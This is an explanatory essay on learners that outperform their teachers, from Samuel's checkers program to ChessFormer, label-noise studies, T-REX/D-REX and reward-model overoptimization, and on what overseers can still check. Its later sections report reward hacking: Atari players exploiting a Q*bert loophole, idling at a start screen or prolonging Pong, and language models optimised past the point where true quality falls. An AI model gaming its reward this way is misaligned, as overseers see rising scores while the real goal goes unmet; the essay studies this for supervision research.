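# When Learners Outperform Their Teachers, and What That Means for Supervising Them

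## What does it mean for a learner to outperform its teacher?

Machine learning systems learn from examples, ratings and trial and error rather than from step-by-step instructions. People often supply the examples and ratings, and the system sometimes performs the task better than those people do. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a chess model on game transcripts, and it sometimes played better than every player in them.

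A learner that outperforms its teacher raises a problem for supervision, which usually relies on the supervisor being more competent. A driving instructor can correct a pupil because the instructor drives better. Once the pupil is the better driver, some of the instructor's corrections will be wrong, and the instructor may be unable to tell which.

### The vocabulary

In a restaurant kitchen, the apprentice is the *learner*, the system that training changes. A *teacher* is any source of the training signal, the information to which the learner adjusts. In AI, the teacher may be a person or another model. A chef who dices an onion for the apprentice to copy is a *demonstrator*, a teacher who performs the task. A colleague who tastes two soups and picks the better one is a *labeler*, a teacher who marks answers as right or wrong or chooses between them. The labeler may be unable to make soup.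 The head chef who decides whether a plate leaves the kitchen is the *overseer*, the person responsible for checking what the trained learner produces.

*Ground truth* is the correct answer or the real outcome, whether or not anyone involved knows it. For example, a chicken can be undercooked even if every cook in the kitchen believes it is done.

*Imitation learning* trains a system to reproduce what its teachers did. An apprentice who learns this way picks up the chef's knife grip and also the chef's habit of oversalting. *Reinforcement learning* trains a system by trial and error to get a higher score, called the *reward*. An apprentice can learn this way without a chef to copy, by baking forty loaves at different oven temperatures and keeping the temperature that makes the bread rise highest. But if the tallest loaf isn't the best one, the apprentice will still learn to bake the tallest.

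Often no simple measurement captures what people want, and asking a person to judge every attempt would take too long. Developers then train a *reward model*, a network that learns from human rankings or comparisons to predict which behaviour people would rate higher. In the kitchen, this is like an assistant who has watched the owner compare soups for a month and can now guess what the owner would think of a new one. The apprentice can practise against those guesses without the owner there, but the guesses will repeat the owner's mistakes and add some of the assistant's.

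### Better than which teacher?

"The learner beat its teachers" can mean that it beat the average teacher, that it beat the best teacher, or that it reached the best score it could have got from correct labels. That last score is the learner's ceiling, which we can measure by training the same system on the same questions with every answer correct. A more capable learner usually has a higher ceiling.

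Suppose three teachers score 60, 70 and 80 on a test. Their average is 70 and the best score is 80.

| Learner | Score | Its ceiling with correct labels | Beats the average teacher (70)? | Beats the best teacher (80)? | Reaches its ceiling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 90 | Yes | No | No |
| B | 85 | 90 | Yes | Yes | No |
| C | 90 | 90 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| D | 72 | 72 | Yes | No | Yes |

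Learner A outperforms its teachers on average but would be a poor replacement for the best one. Learner B outperforms all three teachers but scores five points lower than it would have with correct teaching. Learner D is a small system that has learned all it can from its training and is still worse than the best teacher. With only one teacher, the average and the best are the same, so there are only two claims to distinguish.

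The choice of test questions matters as much as the choice of benchmark. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines "transcendence" as a model achieving a higher average reward than its best single expert on a given distribution of test inputs. Suppose a lawyer scores 95 on law and 35 on cryptography, a cryptographer has the reverse scores, and a learner scores 80 on both. On a test divided equally between the subjects, each human averages 65 and the learner wins by 15 points. On a test that is nine-tenths law, the lawyer averages 89 and the learner still scores 80. A client with a legal question should go to the lawyer, even though the learner won the first test.

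Measuring the ceiling is difficult because it requires correct labels, which are scarce on exactly the tasks where people have fallen behind.

### Where the extra skill comes from

A learner with many teachers can outperform each of them by combining what they teach. When the teachers make different mistakes, those mistakes tend to cancel out. The learner can also combine their specialities, learning law from the lawyers and cryptography from the cryptographers, even if no single teacher knows both.

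The learner may also have known a good deal before the teaching began. Suppose a restaurant hires a fluent French speaker to take telephone orders and trains her with a French script full of grammatical mistakes. She learns from the script what the job is, but does it in the correct French she already speaks. Similarly, a large language model has been trained on a great deal of text before anyone labels an example of a particular task, and imperfect labels may be enough to indicate which of its abilities the teacher wants.

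A learner can also gain skill from experience. A game's rules determine who won, and bread either rises in the oven or doesn't, regardless of how well any human plays or bakes. The learner can try things that no teacher has tried and keep what works.

Finally, some teachers can judge more than they can do. A diner can recognise a good soup without being able to cook one. The mathematician Norbert Wiener made a similar point about games in *God and Golem, Inc.*, a book from the early 1960s. He observed that a player may be very unsure how to win but have no doubt about whether someone has won. This requires the activity to have a criterion of success that people can recognise objectively. Without one, he wrote, learning is like the croquet match in *Alice in Wonderland*, where the Queen of Hearts keeps changing the rules and winning has no meaning. Checkers meets this condition easily, cooking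 less well, and a legal strategy whose results take years to appear hardly at all.

### Two jobs and three tests

An overseer can have two jobs: supplying the training signal and checking the outputs. The term "human supervision" often covers both, but they happen at different times and call for different abilities. A hospital that buys a program for reading scans must check the program's readings, though it had no part in the training. A labeler paid to compare answers may never see the finished system at work. When one person does both jobs, the same blind spot can introduce errors in training and then hide them during checking. For example, a chef who cannot taste bitterness will train an apprentice to make bitter soup and then approve it.

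Outperformance affects training and evaluation differently. If a game's rules supply the reward, no human has to judge each move as the learner trains, so the limits of human skill do little to hinder training, but someone still has to decide whether to trust the result.

Three tests help to describe that person's position: whether they can check the result, whether they can follow the reasons for it, and whether they would notice a failure. With satellite navigation, for example, a driver can check that the device led to the right address, but may not be able to follow why it left the motorway early. If every route were five minutes longer than necessary, most drivers would never notice, because they never drive the alternative. Checking means deliberately looking at one result, whereas noticing covers everything nobody chose to look at and has to happen while there is still time to act.

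### Samuel's checkers program and Wiener's warning

These questions arose early in machine learning. Arthur Samuel wrote a checkers program at IBM. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), he reported that a computer could learn to play better than the person who wrote its program, in this case himself, in eight or ten hours of machine play.

The program looked several moves ahead and scored the positions it could reach. It then chose its move on the assumption that the opponent would always reply with whatever was worst for the machine. The score was a weighted sum:

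score = (piece advantage) + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₁₆f₁₆

Each f measures a feature of the board, and each w is that feature's weight. Samuel supplied 38 features, and the program used 16 at a time. The program had to find the weights itself, including whether each feature counted for or against a player. After each move, it compared the score it had earlier given a position with the score it now got by looking further ahead. If the later score was higher, the earlier one had probably been too low, so the program gave more weight to the features that had raised the position's score.

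The program practiced by playing against itself as two players, which Samuel named Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights during play, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. When Alpha won, Beta adopted Alpha's scoring. Once Alpha had lost enough games, usually three, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, on the assumption that Alpha's learning had gone wrong.

Samuel fixed one part of the training signal himself, the rule that having more pieces than the opponent is good. He noted that with the sign reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers and could only get better at giving pieces away. The fixed term also kept the program from learning a useless score. Without it, a program trained to make its earlier scores agree with its later ones could succeed perfectly by counting the squares on the board, a number that never changes and has no bearing on who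 is winning.

Fairly good amateurs who played Samuel's checkers program midway through its first series of 28 practice games found it "tricky but beatable", and by the end it was approaching what Samuel called better-than-average play. It still could not win an ending with two kings against one in a double corner. By Wiener's account, it beat Samuel rather consistently for a considerable period. Samuel was no checkers expert, however, and after some further instruction and practice he could beat it again. Years later, a much stronger version still could not outplay checkers masters, as Samuel acknowledged in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*. The program had outperformed its one teacher for a time without outperforming the best players, a difference observers lost sight of. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, the work left a false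 impression that checkers was a "solved" game, and researchers largely ignored the game for more than 25 years.

Samuel was well placed to oversee his program. He could tell from the rules who had won, and the program regularly printed its leading features and their standing, so he could see which ones mattered most in its play, even if some were unrelated to the usual lore of the game. Noticing failures was harder. In the first 28 games of a second series Alpha won 18, lost four and drew six, against 16 wins and 12 losses in the 28 games of the earlier series. Samuel warned that the two records were not strictly comparable, because Beta had adopted Alpha's improvements less often, partly by design and partly because a programming error had disabled the adoption step for some of the tests. Alpha's better record may therefore have come partly from playing a weaker opponent.

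Wiener (1960) drew a darker lesson from the same machine. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, he argued that machines can exceed some of their designers' limitations and may be both effective and dangerous when they do. He cited checkers programs that outplayed their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play.

Wiener's main concern was speed. He accepted that people might in principle be able to understand anything a machine does, but they could reach that understanding long after the machine had finished, just as a driver may react only after the car has hit a wall. Automatic programming also deprives designers of an effective grasp of how the machine reaches its conclusions, so people might lack the information to know when to turn it off. His example was a bottle factory that a machine runs for maximum output. The owner may go bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning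 that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener concluded that if people cannot step in once the machine is running, they had better be sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want.

Samuel replied in *Science* on September 16, 1960. In the extract in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he denied that a machine has a will and insisted that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer set. He still held this view in *Artificial Intelligence* (Samuel, 1962), where he called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

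Wiener granted in his later book that the designer had, in one sense, built in everything the machine did. But he argued that the designer need not have foreseen all of its new habits, and that if Samuel had foreseen them, he should have been able to beat the machine easily.

Samuel's own paper supports him on the program's aim, which was entirely his, as the give-away example shows, but it supports Wiener on the weights, which Samuel left for the program to discover. Checkers did not really test Wiener's fear about speed, because the machine took about 30 seconds per move and Samuel could step in by hand and restore an earlier state whenever learning went wrong. But Samuel's reply does not answer the bottle factory example, in which the warehouse still filled up even though the owner chose the purpose and the machinery added none of its own.

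## How can a model that imitates people beat each of them?

Samuel's program improved by playing games, but a model that only imitates people has only their examples to learn from. A language model, for example, learns to predict the next word in text that people wrote, and it is rewarded for predicting their mistakes as well as their insights. Zhang and colleagues worked out when such a model can outperform every person it imitates.

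### Copying a crowd gives average results

Suppose two chess players, Anna and Boris, often reach a position with only one good move. Anna plays it 40% of the time and otherwise pushes a pawn, which loses her queen. Boris also plays the good move 40% of the time, but otherwise makes a bad knight move. A model trained on equal numbers of their games, with the players' names removed, learns to average their choices: 40% good move, 30% pawn push, 30% knight move. If it chooses moves with those probabilities, it plays the good move 40% of the time, the same as Anna and Boris.

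The same holds for any number of experts. Let f₁ to fₖ be k experts, each equally likely to supply any training example, and let R be the average reward that someone earns on the test. A learner with unlimited data learns the average of the experts' probabilities, so its reward is the average of their rewards:

R(learner) = (R(f₁) + R(f₂) + … + R(fₖ)) / k ≤ the largest R(fᵢ)

Transcendence requires a higher reward than the best single expert earns. A learner that reproduces the mixture faithfully never achieves this, because its reward is an average of the experts' rewards, and an average cannot be larger than the largest number in it. This is Proposition 1 of Zhang and colleagues.

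### Lowering the temperature

*Temperature*, written τ, is a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its likeliest outputs. It applies when the model is used, so it changes nothing the model has learned. The usual rule for language models raises each probability p to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

new probability of y = p(y)^(1/τ) / (sum of p^(1/τ) over all options)

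At τ = 1 nothing changes. At τ = 0.5 the probability of the good move in the example rises from 40% to 47%, at 0.1 it rises to 90%, and at 0.001 the model plays the move almost every time. The model is now better than both players in this position. Lowering the temperature on a copy of Anna alone would have made it play worse, because her most likely move is the pawn push. Pooling helps because both players sometimes choose the good move but make different mistakes.

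At a temperature near zero, the model in effect chooses by a vote among the experts. Each expert splits one vote among the options in proportion to how often he or she would choose them, and the option with the largest total wins, even with less than half the votes. By Proposition 2, a low enough temperature produces transcendence exactly when choosing the winning option scores higher on average than the best expert does.

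Zhang and colleagues proved that two kinds of teaching meet this condition. In one, a single expert knows the right answer but sometimes picks at random. In the other, each expert is perfect in one area and guesses at random everywhere else, and the test covers at least two areas. Suppose 100 such specialists answer questions with ten options each. On any question, one specialist knows the answer and 99 guess, so the right option gets 10.9% of the votes and each wrong option gets 9.9%. The most popular option is always right, although each specialist scores only about 11% on a test that covers all the areas equally. The proof assumes unlimited data, which matters here because the right option leads by only one percentage point.

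### When the crowd shares a mistake

A more ordinary crowd shows both the strength of voting and its weakness. Suppose 101 labelers answer questions with two options, each is right 55% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right whenever at least 51 of them are, and the chance of that is

Σ (from j = 51 to 101) C(101, j) × 0.55^j × 0.45^(101−j) ≈ 0.84

where C(101, j) is the number of ways to choose which j labelers are right. With 1,001 labelers the figure is about 99.9%. Comparisons between two outputs benefit from the same arithmetic.

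Suppose 71 of the 101 labelers believe that the capital of Australia is Sydney rather than Canberra. The vote is then wrong every time the question comes up, and a larger crowd with the same beliefs would only make that result more certain. If a tenth of the test consists of questions like this, the vote still scores about 76%, while even a labeler who avoids every shared mistake can expect only about 60%. The learner outperforms all its teachers but gets every one of those questions wrong, while a random labeler would get about 30% of them right.

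Real crowds usually fall between independent errors and a single common belief. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this in language models that judge other models' answers. Across ten judges, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, which made the ten worth about 3.5 independent judges. A standard formula for n equally correlated votes, n / (1 + (n − 1) × 0.21), also gives about 3.5 when n is 10, and its result stays below five however many judges are added.

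*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) explains that independent mistakes scatter over many wrong answers, whereas correlated mistakes can concentrate on one wrong answer and give it a majority. Asking one model the same question repeatedly helps little because it tends to repeat its own errors. Discussion among copies may not help either. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), groups of three copies of one model were no more accurate after deliberating than the average of their separate estimates. A learner whose only teacher is one weak model has a similar problem, because it has no second teacher whose different mistakes could cancel the first one's.

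### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested their theory on chess. They trained three transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on games from the website Lichess. The first was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, the second up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. The models, called ChessFormer, each had 50 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and received the games as text. They were not given a board, the rules or the players' ratings, and nothing restricted them to legal moves. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. The researchers rated each model by having it play 300 games against three levels of the chess engine Stockfish.

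| Highest rating in the training games | Result at temperature 0.001 | Better than its best teacher? |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | About 1500 | Yes |
| 1300 | About 1500 | Yes |
| 1500 | Did not surpass its data | No |

Most of the gain came from a small share of positions. Lowering the temperature raised Stockfish's estimate of the first model's chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points, but by more than five points in some positions. This fits how weaker players tend to lose. They play reasonably for a while and then blunder. If they blunder in different ways, the most common move among them will often avoid the blunder.

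Zhang and colleagues think the model with the best teachers failed to surpass them because those teachers played too much alike. They measured how much players varied their moves in the same position, using a score that is zero when everyone plays the same move and one when every legal move is equally common. Variety fell as the rating limit rose from 1000 to 1300 to 1500. On their account, a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random slips, so averaging can remove the slips. But the gap between 1500 and 2000 players is more than random slips. Most 1500 players share the same weaknesses, so averaging their moves cannot correct them.

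The chess evidence for this explanation is limited. It comes from three datasets, and the researchers could measure variety only in positions with more than 100 recorded moves, which leaves out most of the middle of the game. The results would also fit a simpler explanation, that a model of this size playing from text alone can't get much above a rating of 1500, whoever teaches it. But in a separate simulation with five artificial experts, the learner beat the best of them when the experts differed widely and the temperature was low, as the theory predicts.

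Other chess research shows that imitation can preserve mistakes that people share. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) looked for known human biases in the play of Maia, a network trained to predict human moves. It found most of them, including a preference for captures and checks over quieter moves, but not the reluctance to move pieces backwards.

### Learning from bad labels

Researchers saw the same effect in image recognition years earlier. Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Said What*, trained a small network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. With correct labels, the network misread 1.01% of the test images. When the researchers changed half the labels to random wrong digits, the error rose only to 2.29%. With 80% of the labels wrong, the error was 8.23%, so the network was still far more accurate than the labels it learned from.

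Voting explains this result too. With 80% of the labels wrong, a picture of a seven has a 20% chance of being labeled "seven" and about a 9% chance of being labeled as any particular wrong digit, so "seven" is still its most likely label. However, Guan and colleagues found that training the network on 60,000 of these labels was only about as effective as training it on 1,000 correct ones.

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, added 100 randomly labeled images for every correctly labeled one and still got more than 90% accuracy on MNIST. When they concentrated the errors on particular wrong digits, the network stayed accurate until the most common wrong label was about as frequent as the right one. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves a matching limit for errors spread evenly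 over K options. With enough data, certain networks can reach the best possible accuracy as long as the share of wrong labels is below (K − 1)/K. For ten digits that limit is 90%, the point at which the right label stops being the most common.

Errors are much harder to remove this way when a task has many steps. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) proves that a learner can still recover a noisy expert's intended behaviour from recordings, but that the difficulty grows exponentially with the length of the task. For example, if an expert slips on one step in ten, only about one 50-step demonstration in 200 has no slips. A learner that can ask the expert about its own attempts avoids this exponential growth.

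Human labelers also differ in skill, which a simple vote ignores. Guan and colleagues studied eye doctors who graded photographs of the retina for diabetic damage. Two doctors gave the same photograph the same grade only 55.4% of the time, and a doctor who graded a photograph twice gave the same grade 70.7% of the time. A network that learned the doctors' average opinion disagreed with a panel of specialists on 23.83% of test images. When the researchers instead had the network predict each doctor's opinion separately and then learn how much weight to give each prediction, the disagreement fell to 20.58%. This compares two ways of training, so it doesn't establish that the network graded better than the doctors.

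Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, brought a similar idea to language models. Their method treats each label as a blend of the model's own prediction and a random guess:

P(labeler i gives label y) = βᵢ × P(model predicts y) + (1 − βᵢ)/K

Here βᵢ is labeler i's reliability, which the method estimates during training without using known correct answers. On a set of Wikipedia comments that crowd workers had rated for toxicity, one model reached 73.1% accuracy with this method, 70.8% with all the raw labels and 66.6% with majority votes. Voting did worst because the researchers had deliberately included many unreliable workers, who could outvote the reliable ones.

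In one of their simulations, three artificial labelers answered two-option questions. One was right 90% of the time and the other two only 10%, so about 37% of the labels were correct. The largest model trained directly on these labels scored 26%, worse than the labels themselves, because learning the most common answer amplifies shared errors as well as shared knowledge. With REALM, the same model scored 76%, close to the 78% it reached with correct labels. The two bad labelers mostly agreed with each other, so the labels alone gave little reason to trust the good one. The model's earlier training on other text probably led it to favor the good labeler.

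### Denoising, selection and generalization

REALM requires a record of who supplied each label, and ordinary text rarely comes with that information in a usable form. But people tend to write more about subjects they know, and a learner can benefit from that without identifying anyone. Abreu and colleagues call this *skill selection*. They distinguish it from *skill denoising*, in which errors cancel out as they do in the vote, and from *skill generalization*, in which the learner combines knowledge from several experts to answer a question none of them could.

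To study all three, the researchers invented a world of about 25,000 fictional people, places and things, connected by about 54,500 facts. Simulated experts wrote paragraphs about this world, and the researchers trained existing language models on them. Because the world was fictional, the models could not have known the facts beforehand.

In the denoising test, each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and had false beliefs about the rest. A model that learned from 100 of these experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero. At temperature 1 it stayed near the experts' level, as Proposition 1 predicts. The experts' false beliefs were independent, which is the most favourable case for a vote.

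In the selection test, the experts had specialities and wrote mainly about them. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts. Proposition 1 assumes that every expert is equally likely to supply every example. Selection drops this assumption, so it can work without lowering the temperature. The lawyer and the cryptographer described earlier each score 95 in their own subject and 35 in the other. If each writes three quarters of the text on their own subject, a faithful copy of the mixture scores 0.75 × 95 + 0.25 × 35 = 80 on both, as the learner in that example did.

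For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues proved that a faithful copy can beat both only if

E[(rₐ(x) − r_b(x)) × (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0

where r is an expert's reward on question x, g is the chance that text about x came from that expert, and E is the average over the test. In words, whoever is better on a question must also tend to write more about it. Selection therefore works poorly on a subject such as miracle diets, if the people who write most about it are the ones who understand it least.

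Generalization was much harder. Suppose one expert knows that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, and another knows that Morrathis Voidstrider governs it. Neither can say who governs the place where Glimmerhold died, because answering takes two steps, or "hops", and each expert has only one of the facts. The training data included 80,000 two-hop examples that individual experts could answer, and the researchers then tested the model on questions that needed facts from two experts. It got 34% right, compared with 20% for simple statistical shortcuts, although it had learned almost all the single facts. More varied phrasing in the training paragraphs raised the score to 37%. Having the model write the linking fact first, a technique called *chain of thought*, raised it to more than 60%.

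Abreu and colleagues theorise that a learner biased towards simple solutions should switch from memorising answers to combining facts once the two-hop examples outnumber the single facts by enough to offset the added complexity of combining. There were 80,000 two-hop examples and about 54,500 single facts, yet accuracy rose steadily with the number of examples and was still low at the end. Either combining facts adds a lot of complexity for these networks, or their bias towards simple solutions is weaker than the theory assumes.

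Larger models have similar trouble when they cannot write out their steps. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models on questions about birth years. They answered at least 99.1% of the one-hop questions correctly, but most were near random guessing on the two-hop version. Only transformers with eight billion parameters reached about 50%, and they lost most of their advantage with 500 tokens of background text, roughly a page. Zhang and Chen's *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026) found that a standard transformer answered almost no two-hop questions if the linking item had never appeared in a two-hop training example. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites evidence that a model often retrieves the linking fact but fails to use it in its later layers, so recall may not be the main obstacle.

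People's writing may also teach a model things that no writer knew in advance. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that people record events they could not have predicted. For example, a doctor writes down a test result that surprised her. A model that learns to predict such results accurately has to understand the illness better than she does. This argument is about what imitation makes possible in principle, and it doesn't establish how much of a current model's skill comes from this source.

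### What an overseer can still check

When a model outperforms its teachers through denoising or selection, an overseer can usually still check each answer, because some human could have given it. Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not. A lawyer can check the model's legal answers and a cryptographer can check its answers about ciphers, but an overseer who is neither needs to know which expert to ask.

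The reasons for a move are harder to follow. At low temperature, ChessFormer plays roughly the move that the crowd would play most often, but it doesn't reproduce the players' arguments for that move. Those players may have chosen it for different reasons, or for no reason at all.

Noticing failures is the weakest point. A vote removes the errors that people disagree about, which are also the ones a second person is most likely to catch. It leaves the errors most people make, and the overseer may well make them too. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared people with 46 language models on everyday reasoning problems and found that their mistakes were closely aligned. Testing won't reveal these errors if the answer key comes from the same crowd. The learner that was right 76% of the time would score 100% if it were graded against the majority opinion of the 101 labelers.

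With generalization, no single expert can confirm the answer. If the model writes down the linking fact, one expert can confirm where Glimmerhold died and another can confirm who governs Galadron Abyss. If it gives only a name, the overseer has to find the link before anyone can check it. Even a written link needs a separate check, because a model can reach the right name through the wrong place, and Abreu and colleagues scored only the final answers.

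## How does a reward learned from poor demonstrations lead to better behaviour?

A crowd's independent errors can cancel out, but often there is only one teacher. Suppose a woman with shaky hands wants to teach a robot to pour tea. If the robot copies her, it will spill about as much as she does. But if she pours three times, spilling half the tea, then a third, then a quarter, and tells the robot which attempts were best and worst, it can infer that less spilling is better. It may then find a way to pour without spilling any, even though she never did.

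*Inverse reinforcement learning* starts with behaviour and looks for a reward that explains it. Most early methods looked for a reward that made the demonstrator's behaviour nearly the best possible, so a learner that maximised it did about as well as the demonstrator. Such a method might conclude that the woman wants some tea on the table. A reward of zero for everything would also fit, because it makes every way of pouring equally good, but her ranking rules out both explanations.

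### T-REX: learning a reward from a ranking

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into a method called T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation) in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. They tested it mainly on Atari video games. For each game, they took 12 recordings of a partly trained program playing badly and ranked them from worst to best by their true scores.

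A network then learned to give each moment of play a reward. The reward for a clip is the sum of the rewards for its moments. If clip j comes from a better recording than clip i, and their totals are Rⱼ and Rᵢ, the network's estimate that j is better is

P(j better than i) = exp(Rⱼ) / (exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ))

and its penalty, or loss, is −log P. If the better clip has a total of 5 and the worse one 3, the estimate is 88% and the loss is 0.13. With the totals reversed, the estimate is 12% and the loss is 2.13. Training adjusts the network to make the loss small across all the pairs.

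Twelve recordings make only 66 pairs, so for most games the researchers cut the recordings into short clips and used 6,000 pairs of those. They also covered the score on the screen so that the network couldn't just read it. They then trained a new player by reinforcement learning for 50 million frames, using the learned reward in place of the score and no human feedback.

The reward depends on what appears on the screen, not on which buttons the demonstrator pressed, so the player can reach high-reward screens using different actions. The reward can also apply to situations that no demonstrator reached, which is the *extrapolation* in the method's name. In Space Invaders, the screen with the highest learned reward showed every alien destroyed, although no demonstration had got that far.

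| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX with true rankings | T-REX with human rankings | Human comparisons that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 63% |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 | 88% |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0.03 | 59% |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 | 78% |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 | 80% |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 76% |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 | 80% |
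| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 | 85% |

With true rankings, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. These scores are averages for the best of three training runs, so a typical run may have done worse. T-REX scored nothing on Hero, where the player has to find a way through a maze, blow up walls and rescue people. The results were similar with recordings of human beginners. T-REX beat the best beginner at Q*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball, but not at Ms Pacman or Montezuma's Revenge, which also combine mazes with several objectives.

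For the human rankings, online workers watched pairs of recordings and chose the better performance. The researchers collected six opinions on each pair, used the most common one and dropped ties. The resulting rankings were 63% to 88% accurate in seven games and 59% accurate in Enduro, where learning failed completely. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. Ranking accuracy alone doesn't explain where it succeeded, because it did so in Beam Rider with 63% accuracy but failed in Hero with 78%.

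A learner can outperform its demonstrator and still do much worse than one trained on the true reward. In one test, a simulated two-legged robot called HalfCheetah had to run as far as it could. The best of its poorest demonstrations covered 12.5 units of distance. A robot trained with T-REX covered 46.9, while one trained on the true reward covered 199. The T-REX robot had learned a faster version of its demonstrator's crawl.

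### D-REX: making the ranking automatically

Ranking recordings takes effort, and sometimes a teacher has only a few recordings of about the same quality. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) removes the need for a human ranking. Its method, D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation), first trains a program to imitate the demonstrator. It then makes the imitator worse by replacing a share of its actions with random ones, from 2% to 100% for Atari. D-REX ranks the resulting recordings from least to most random, on the assumption that more randomness means worse play, and passes them to T-REX.

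In the tea example, the robot would copy the woman's pouring, then pour with its arm jerking a little, then a lot. More jerking spills more tea, so the robot can learn that spilling is bad without anyone telling it. D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, including six of seven Atari games. The exception was Pong, where it scored −9.5 and the best demonstration scored 14.

The method assumes that performance falls steadily as noise increases, but *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) points out that this may not hold in more complex tasks. The method could also reward a consistent bad habit. If the woman always pours into the saucer first, random movements will make that habit rarer, and the robot may learn that it is part of good pouring.

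### When is the learner guaranteed to win?

Brown and colleagues also proved a condition under which a learner must beat its demonstrator. The *return* is the total reward over time, with a reward t steps in the future multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount γ is slightly less than one. The learner is certain to win if

(best possible return) − (demonstrator's return) > ε_Φ + 2‖ε‖∞ / (1 − γ)

Here ‖ε‖∞ is the largest error in the learned reward over all states, or situations the learner could be in. The term ε_Φ measures how far the learner's behaviour is from the best possible behaviour, in terms of the features the learned reward uses.

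Suppose the discount is 0.99 and the learned reward is never wrong by more than 0.01. The reward might be 0.01 too high in every state the learner visits and 0.01 too low in every state the best player would visit, which makes a difference of 0.02 per step. At this discount the steps have a combined weight of 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100, so the errors can reduce the learner's return by 2 units. If ε_Φ is zero, the learner is certain to beat a demonstrator who falls 5 units short of the best possible return, but not one who falls 1 unit short. With an error of 0.05 per state, the possible loss rises to 10 units, and the learner is no longer certain to beat either demonstrator.

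The formula shows why poor demonstrators are easier to beat, but an overseer could rarely use it. It depends on the best possible return, which nobody knows, and on the largest error in any state, including states that no demonstration reached. A learner can also beat its demonstrator without meeting the condition.

### Good scores for the wrong reasons

One example comes from Q*bert, a game in which the player hops around a pyramid while a snake called Coily gives chase. The reward that T-REX learned was a poor guide to the true scores of better players, yet the player trained on it scored 32,346. Brown and colleagues found that this player had learned a repeatable way to score points by making Coily jump off the edge, which none of the demonstrations showed.

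D-REX also scored highly on Q*bert, by exploiting what Brown and colleagues call a known loophole that allows almost unlimited points. They trained another player with a reward of +1 for every moment the game lasted, and it scored 17,074, compared with 850 for the best demonstration. A player can therefore score very well at Q*bert without learning anything about what the demonstrator was trying to do. Whether such a score counts as success depends on whether the teacher wanted points or the game played in the usual way.

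The Pong result is weaker than it looks in the table. A Pong score is the player's points minus the opponent's, so the demonstrations' negative scores mean that all 12 were losses. The new player improved on its teachers, losing by only two points on average, but the learned reward had come to favour long games with no clear winner instead of wins. This may be because, among players who always lose, the better ones last longer, which would make length look like a sign of skill.

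Some early D-REX players sat at the start screen, collecting a small reward at every moment. The researchers had to notice this before they could fix it, which they did by adding recordings of a player doing nothing and ranking them last.

### Pushing a learned reward too far

These players exploited errors in their rewards, and longer training gives a learner more chances to find such errors. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effect in language models, which developers often train on rewards learned from human comparisons. Because human judgments are expensive, a large "gold" reward model replaced the human judges. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which the researchers used to train and test smaller reward models. They then optimised a language model against the smaller models and tracked its score from the gold model.

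One way to optimise is to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest learned reward. With this method, the gold score followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the answers have moved from the original model's, α is the early rate of improvement and β is how quickly errors take over. (Formally, d is the square root of a standard measure called the KL divergence.) If α is 1 and β is 0.1, the gold score climbs to 2.5 at d = 5 and is back to zero at d = 10. The learned reward keeps rising, so someone who watched only that number would see steady progress. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, with log d in place of the second d.

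If longer answers are usually better in the training comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the language model will then keep adding words after they stop helping. Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak, but a penalty for moving away from the original model only had the same effect as stopping training early. The experiment also leaves out the problem that human labelers may prefer answers that merely look right.

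Later research found the same pattern with other kinds of reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found it with rewards based on written marking criteria. In its medical test, the independent score peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and then fell, while the training score kept rising to 72%.

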